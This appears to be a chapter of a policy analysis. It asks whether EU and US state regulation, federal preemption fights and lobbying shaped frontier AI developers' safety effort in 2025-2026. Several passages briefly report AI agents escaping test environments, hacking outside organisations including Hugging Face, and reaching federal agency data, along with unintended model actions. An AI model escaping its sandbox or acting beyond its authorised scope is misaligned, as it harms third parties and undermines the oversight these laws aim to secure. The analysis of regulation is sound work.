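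## The European Union's AI Act as a threat that remained

The European Union was bringing AI safety rules into force in 2025 while the US federal government was abandoning its own. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about six months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If developers respond to the strictest government they face, as the several-regulators explanation holds, the Act could have kept their safety effort up after the federal threat receded.

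### What the Act requires

The lighter duties apply to models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. By default, this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, and it can also add a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users.

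The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, also requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks from its development, release or use. This goes further than Biden's order, which at first required no testing.

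Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €3 billion for a developer with annual sales of €100 billion, and €15 million for any developer with sales below €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it, which could cost a large developer more than the fine.

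The Act turned much voluntary safety work into legal compliance. If a developer tested a model in spring 2025 to prepare for the European rules, the test was voluntary, but by September the same test was compliance, even though nobody could fine the company for skipping it until August 2026. The Act can help explain why safety work continued, but most of what it explains after August 2025 isn't preemptive self-regulation, because the rules already existed and developers were unsure only how strictly the Commission would apply them.

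### What a company gets for signing the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

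Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Initially, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would also treat a signatory as acting in good faith even if it hadn't yet put every measure in place.

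Companies in the American 33/50 programme seem to have received a similar reduction in scrutiny, but the Commission offered its reduction openly. A company can therefore have good reason to sign even if it doesn't intend to do more safety work, so a signature is weak evidence of effort.

The safety chapter is fairly demanding. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model it releases. It has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It also promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria that it largely sets itself. California's law requires no such promise, so the code was the closest thing to a legal pause commitment that American developers faced after the federal retreat.

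### The same law and different choices

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on the Commission's list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. The main Chinese developers haven't signed the code.

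The same Act applies to all these companies if they offer their models in Europe. Comparing their choices with their scores on the July 2026 AI Safety Index, where an A+ is worth 4.3, gives a rough test of how much the law made their safety efforts more alike.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signatory | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signatory | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signatory (as Google) | 2.01 |
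| Meta | Refused | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signatory | 0.33 |

The signatories include the three highest-scoring companies and the lowest-scoring one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing committed them mostly to things they already did. Their high scores probably reflect practices that made signing easy more than any effect of signing.

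Meta and xAI are more informative. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose although it had rejected the code, while xAI's fell although it had accepted the code's safety chapter. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking its danger thresholds to model release decisions. The Act may still have pushed Meta to improve, since refusing the code didn't exempt the company from the Act, but California's law could equally have done so.

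Meta's refusal is also evidence of how seriously it took the European threat. Meta gave up easier treatment, which makes sense if it thought the code would burden it more than the Act alone or that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act strictly. Kaplan's complaint supports the first explanation. But Meta announced its decision in the same summer that the US Commerce Department told CAISI to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, and it may have counted on some help from the US government.

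So these developers differed greatly in their safety effort even though the law applied equally to all of them. The law may have raised every company's effort, but it can't explain why Anthropic does so much more than xAI.

### Whether the deadlines changed safety frameworks

xAI provides the best evidence from timing. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline of May for finishing it. It announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter, and it released the finished framework on 20 August. The company had promised a framework at Seoul, so it had other reasons to write one, but those hadn't been enough to make it finish on time.

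The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. California's duties began in January 2026, between the two European dates, so it is usually impossible to tell from an update's timing which law prompted it.

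The content of an update can sometimes suggest which law prompted it. European law covers harmful manipulation, where a model persuades people on a large scale to act against their own interests (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). California's law doesn't include it among its catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the code. That looks like a response to Europe, although Google's researchers had studied manipulation for years and the company might have added the threshold anyway. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, even though experts were already drafting the code.

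European rules also did not stop companies from weakening their most demanding promise, the public commitment to pause. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened theirs in early 2025, when they knew the Act's duties were coming. Anthropic did so in February 2026, about half a year after signing a code under which it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Anthropic may have thought that the code made part of its own promise redundant. More likely, the code was loose enough to allow the change, because it lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, whereas the old policy had specified particular safeguards.

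Developers that responded to Europe seem to have mostly changed their practices worldwide. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, for example, applies to its models generally, not to a European version. Companies do sometimes treat Europe differently, but they do so by withholding products. Meta's licence for Llama 4 bars people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images. Meta had earlier blamed a similar decision on Europe's unpredictable regulation, though that dispute was mainly about privacy.

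Information spreads beyond the EU less readily than testing does, because most of what a developer reports under the safety chapter goes to the AI Office in confidence. A company could move details of its tests from a public report to a confidential one, which would lower its score on a public index even if it tested just as much. The decline in openness during 2025 might therefore overstate any decline in effort, though nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can tell by how much.

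The European rules plausibly explain why American developers kept writing frameworks, testing for listed dangers and protecting their model weights after January 2025, because the Act or the code requires all three. They are a poor explanation of why these developers started, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the EU formally adopted the Act in May 2024. They also do not explain anything a company did beyond the rules, such as Anthropic's long public Risk Reports.

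### Enforcement and the simplification package

The European threat seemed strong in 2025 only if companies expected the Commission to use its powers, and they had reasons to doubt that it would. Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. In November, the Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act.

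A developer could reasonably have taken this as a European retreat. But the AI part of the package, which took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI for recruitment or medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, and the package expanded the AI Office's powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published during the negotiations, noted that the delay wouldn't directly affect enforcement against general-purpose models. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but many of the technical standards for high-risk uses were also unfinished. The pressure doesn't seem to have weakened frontier developers' written duties.

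The AI Office began using its powers soon after it got them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a very cooperative approach before August 2026 and dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The Office asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

By then the Commission had a specific reason to ask, because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific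 incidents before.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

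According to Bloomberg's sources, by 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine under these rules.

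The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over testing. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and a model that hacks another company during a test has harmed someone outside the laboratory. If these lawyers are right, the Act gives developers much less reason to be careful with unreleased models than with the ones they sell.

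The episode also shows that the duties achieved little before anyone could enforce them. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By then, developers had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year. OpenAI may have believed that the requirement didn't cover a test, but a company worried about the AI Office would probably have told the office first.

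Staffing limits the threat too. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that those 40 work on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

An invented example shows how much expectations of enforcement matter. A developer with sales of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it puts the chance of that fine at 5 percent, the expected cost is €15 million, which is less than the €40 million it would spend on a testing programme that removed the risk. If a formal investigation raises the chance to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to €60 million and the programme saves money. The European threat probably grew this way in autumn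 2026, even though the duties did not change. It was therefore at its weakest during much of the period when it was needed to replace the lost federal threat.

### Why Mistral came last

Mistral, a French company, is Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. It signed the code and can't easily leave the European market. If the threat of European regulation drives safety effort, Mistral should be among the more careful developers. Instead, in what the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance", it came last of nine in the July 2026 index and had not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit in 2024.

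The most direct reply is that Mistral's models may fall below 10^25 operations, in which case the heavier duties don't apply to them by default, but public figures don't settle whether they do. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about six times a model's parameters (its learned numbers) multiplied by the pieces of text in its training data. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold if Mistral had used more than about 13.6 trillion pieces of text. Meta used over 15 trillion for a model it released the same week. Mistral hasn't published its figure, and its newer models may need more or less computing. Officials depend heavily on companies' statements here as well, and an open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use.

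Mistral's signature is also inconclusive, because a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model can sign the code without committing to the safety chapter. The Commission's list doesn't show which of its general signatories did so.

If Mistral is below the threshold, its low score is consistent with the theory, because a company exempt from the strict duties faces a weaker threat and has less reason to do the work. If it is above the threshold, the case against the European explanation is much stronger, because Mistral depends on the European market more than any other developer and had apparently done very little by June 2026, ten months after the duties began.

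The index could also have missed some of Mistral's work. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and a framework it had given only to the AI Office wouldn't count as published. But other companies' confidential work wouldn't count either, and they scored far higher, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The size of the fines is another possible explanation. A careful testing programme costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the maximum fine depends on sales. If a company has sales of €400 million and the programme costs €30 million, avoiding a €15 million fine wouldn't justify the expense, even if the fine were certain. Only the threat of losing the European market would, and Mistral may doubt that the Commission would ever exclude Europe's most prominent AI developer.

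## State laws and the attempts to override them

While the threat of federal regulation receded, American developers still faced the threat of state laws, since states can regulate AI unless federal law stops them. California nearly adopted a strict law in 2024, and three states had enacted milder ones by July 2026. The federal government spent much of that time trying to block such laws, so a developer had to judge whether a state would act and whether its law would survive.

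### From SB 1047 to three enacted laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

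Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Legislators narrowed it further to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

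New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. The legislature's version would also have required audits, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that this requirement was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

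Illinois restored the audits and became the first state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The table draws mainly on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) for the three enacted laws.

| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
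|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
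| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | Mostly January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks |

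(The law firm Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but KPMG's comparison, which goes provision by provision, finds none in New York's act.)

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also compares the three enacted laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency requirements are also what remained after legislators removed the provisions that companies disliked most. Between 2024 and 2026, companies became much more likely to face a state law, but one that would be much easier to comply with.

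Regulatory threat depends on both how likely a law is to pass and how much it would cost the developer. In an invented example, a developer in mid-2024 sees a 40 percent chance of a state law that would cost it $200 million, so the threat, measured as expected cost, is $80 million. A year later it sees a 90 percent chance of a law that would cost it $20 million, so the threat is $18 million. The threat to this developer has fallen by more than three-quarters, though someone counting bills would conclude that the state threat had grown.

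The fines are small too. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's sales, while the European Union could fine a company of that size about 15 times as much. One such fine wouldn't deter a company from dropping a $30 million testing programme. The company might worry more about a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general, or about its own staff reporting violations. California protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

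A developer can't easily avoid these laws by moving. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), each law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### How voluntary practice became a duty

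Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control over them. Anthropic already did much of this voluntarily, but the law now requires it to do what the framework says, and California can sue if it doesn't.

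If Anthropic makes a promise only in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, breaking it wouldn't breach the compliance framework. But the text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic therefore can't knowingly tell the public that it met a voluntary goal it missed.

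Because the laws start at different times, the same work can be voluntary one year and required in a later one. A developer that hired an independent auditor in 2026 did so before any state required it. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the laws of all three states. California already required a framework by then, so although Crowell & Moring calls OpenAI's voluntary, OpenAI was partly complying with one law and partly preparing for two others. OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, so little of this looks like preemptive self-regulation.

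Some of the most informative disclosures are still voluntary. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers probably also don't have to tell California when an AI agent hacks another company during a test, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California still needs to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

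### Whether the legal minimum held effort up

A legal minimum can stop companies from doing less than the law requires, but it can also discourage them from doing more. Once "we comply with the law" sounds good enough, a company may get no credit for going further.

SB 53 sets a very low minimum for the content of a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it doesn't consider them important. A developer can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version, although for any material change it has to publish its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a retreat public without forbidding it. (Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules.)

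The law sets a higher minimum for publishing test results, where Google and OpenAI had slipped in 2025. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release each new model above the threshold. A late or missing summary is now a violation. The law probably did keep effort from falling here, although it doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be.

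The strongest evidence that a legal minimum can instead lead companies to cut voluntary commitments is Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. California didn't require a pause, so the commitment went beyond the legal minimum. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had loosened similar promises in early 2025, before any state had such a law, so companies evidently cut back even without a legal minimum. Anthropic's public Risk Reports also go beyond the confidential summaries that California asks for on models a company uses internally.

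Grades from outside evaluators don't suggest that companies generally cut back to the legal minimum. California's requirements took effect between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index and applied to large developers on the same terms, but the American companies' grades moved in different directions.

In the economic models, a company has a reason to exceed the law if doing so might prevent a stricter one. Companies still had that reason after SB 53, because legislators didn't treat it as final. Illinois added audits within ten months, and on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed going much further. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), his plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency powers to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A developer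 that does only what SB 53 requires makes such a plan easier to argue for.

Stricter enforcement of a company's own promises could still make it promise less. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is any good. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers face penalties for breaking their frameworks and must publish a summary of the auditor's findings. Suppose a framework contains 40 specific promises, and the developer has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect about two breaches a year, with fines of up to $4 million in total for the first two and an embarrassing audit. With 10 promises, it would expect one breach every two years. Developers can therefore reduce their risk of penalties by keeping their frameworks short and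 vague. If they remove specific promises during 2027, before the first audits, that would be good evidence that the law had reduced effort above the legal minimum.

### Attempts to override state law

Lawyers call a federal override of state law "preemption", which is unrelated to preemptive self-regulation. In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach an override to the annual defence bill.

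President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. Crowell & Moring doubts that the FCC could do this without clear authority from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override them since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

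The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, replies that this comes too late because states have been passing AI laws for five years. The argument is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three frontier laws are very similar and exempt small companies from their main duties. Crowell & Moring advise developers that a single compliance programme can cover all three.

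| Attempt | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Stop states from regulating AI for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Use lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies against state laws | In August 2026 KPMG still found it unclear whether the government would challenge the three frontier laws |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a national framework | Not enacted |
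| Great American AI Act, a draft of June 2026 | Create federal reporting duties and outside audits, and override some state law for three years | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Create federal transparency duties and override state law | Not enacted |

Unlike the moratorium, which would have put nothing in place of the state laws, the two 2026 bills would replace state duties with federal ones. The Institute for Law & AI compares the reporting duties in the Great American AI Act to those of California and New York, and notes that the Act would also set up a system of independent audits under CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates advanced models.

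A developer that wanted to escape regulation therefore had less to gain from an override in 2026 than in 2025. Suppose the state laws cost it $20 million and an override has a 30 percent chance of passing. If the override is a moratorium with no federal duties, the developer's expected cost falls to $14 million. If the override replaces the state laws with $25 million of federal duties, the expected cost rises to $21.5 million. The developer might still support an override with federal duties, because it would prevent the states from adding more expensive requirements later.

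Reports disagree about how much the Great American AI Act would override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year override, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the bill would not override measures such as the Illinois one. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties its override to its federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the override could survive and leave developers with neither state nor federal rules.

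Opponents of state laws also have a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that the Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states, even if Congress passes no law on the subject. The paper was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and so has a direct interest in the answer. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, however, the main court fight is over Colorado. The law Colorado passed in 2024 concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might settle little about frontier models.

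These attempts do not seem to have deterred the states. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the executive order, states were passing more AI laws, not fewer. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026. After the midterm elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) observed that the new Congress wanted to regulate AI but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

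The Senate's vote in July 2025 matters most for the core prediction. Until then, developers could reasonably hope that the federal retreat would free them from state rules too. After the vote, the retreat covered only federal rules, and California's law followed within three months. American developers could therefore expect little regulation from any American government for only about five months, from late January to the end of June 2025. That left very little time to dismantle a safety programme, which may help explain why most developers kept theirs.

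### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

Most opposition to SB 53 came through industry associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would have preferred a federal law. In Illinois, the technology lobby fought SB 315 fiercely but without Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the NYU Stern center. In less than two years, OpenAI went from opposing California's bill to endorsing a law that requires audits.

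Political spending was divided in the same way. Built In reports that several prominent companies have formed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

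This spending is hard to attribute to companies. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law while a donation from Brockman, its president, was paying for campaigns against politicians who wrote such laws. Trade associations create the same problem, because a company can stay silent about a bill while its membership fees pay for the opposition.

By the autumn of 2026 the companies mostly disagreed about which rules they wanted. OpenAI's June blueprint calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic opposes any override unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's own proposal. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Google supports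 annual audits but has taken no explicit position on an override. Meta rejects government review before release and doesn't mention outside audits.

### Did the companies that lobbied hardest volunteer least?

Lobbying and self-regulation are alternative ways to avoid a costly rule. If a company can stop a law by spending $20 million on politics, it has no reason to spend $50 million on voluntary safety work for the same purpose. The companies that fight rules hardest should therefore do the least voluntary safety work. But in Maxwell and colleagues' full model, a firm that has done more voluntarily also lobbies harder against further requirements.

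Four of the five companies fit the simpler prediction, but xAI does not, and with so few companies one such exception makes the pattern unconvincing. Anthropic has supported state rules most consistently and has the highest score on the July 2026 AI Safety Index. OpenAI and Google, which opposed SB 1047 but now accept audits, come next, followed by Meta, the most hostile of the four to state rules. xAI scored about half as much as Meta, although Musk had backed the strictest bill.

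The pattern also has a simpler explanation. A law that requires frameworks, testing and reports places little burden on a company that already does these things and more on one that doesn't. Anthropic could support SB 53 because it had been publishing a framework for two years. On this account, a company's existing safety work determines its lobbying, and companies aren't choosing between safety work and lobbying as ways to avoid regulation.

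Changes within a company over time would be more informative, and the little evidence there is doesn't support the substitution theory. Meta began its campaign spending in the second half of 2025, and its grade then rose. OpenAI moved from opposing state laws to endorsing one, and its grade fell. Both changes in grade were small, and the California law was pushing both companies towards more disclosure at the same time.

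OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill is more revealing than a general call for regulation, because the bill was about to pass and its audits will cost money. The endorsement would fit Denicolò's model, in which a firm backs rules that burden its competitors more than itself, since a large developer with weaker safety practices would find an audit harder to pass. It would make equal sense if OpenAI expected state laws anyway and wanted them to be uniform. OpenAI's plan to put those laws into federal law and then block states from adding to them makes the second explanation more likely.

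## Federal intervention and new voluntary commitments in 2026

While the states were passing these laws, the federal government began to intervene in frontier AI again. This allows a test of the other half of the core prediction, that voluntary effort rises when the threat of regulation returns. But AI agents also began breaking into other organisations' computers that summer, which gave developers reasons to be careful that were unrelated to regulation. The order of events therefore matters for telling the two causes apart.

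| 2026 | Incidents | Signs of regulatory threat | Voluntary effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | | Federal policy still aims mainly to override state laws | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| May | | The White House drafts an order on vetting AI models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing before release |
| June | | Trump signs an order on advanced AI, and the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 | |
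| Summer | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclose incidents of their own | Illinois requires outside audits, and the European Commission gains its enforcement powers | |
| September, before the 29th | OpenAI's agents reach federal agencies' data | The Commission mentions recalling models | Dario Amodei calls for slower development and promises to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
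| 29 September | | Trump still opposes legislation | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| October | Anthropic reports more unintended actions by its models | | Anthropic suspends live internet access in its internal evaluations |
| November | | Democrats win both houses of Congress, and California's governor proposes much stricter rules | Amodei outlines a law. On 30 November Anthropic delays its next training run and OpenAI publishes proposals |

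### Restraint before the threat returned

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. No law required this restriction. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was at least partly real, and Anthropic's test results explain the restriction better than politics does. The restriction was also good publicity. It lasted only about two months for models of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

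The restriction may even have increased the threat of regulation. In the economic models, voluntary effort reassures critics, but Anthropic couldn't explain its caution without publicizing how well Mythos could hack. In May the newsletter Superintelligence reported that NHS England was locking down hundreds of public code repositories, citing Mythos, and that the White House was drafting an executive order on vetting AI.

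The same month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with its predecessor under Biden. These agreements fit the core prediction better than any other voluntary effort in 2026, because the companies made them while officials were deciding what to require and before the summer's incidents. The order Trump signed in June expanded voluntary oversight and left out licensing. The agreements may have helped bring that about, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, where early action makes a regulator try less hard for a law. But a year earlier the Commerce Department had given CAISI the job of making such agreements, so the administration may never have wanted anything stricter.

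Developers could also see that the administration was still reluctant to regulate. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the elimination of Biden's AI policies and the order against state AI laws among Trump's achievements.

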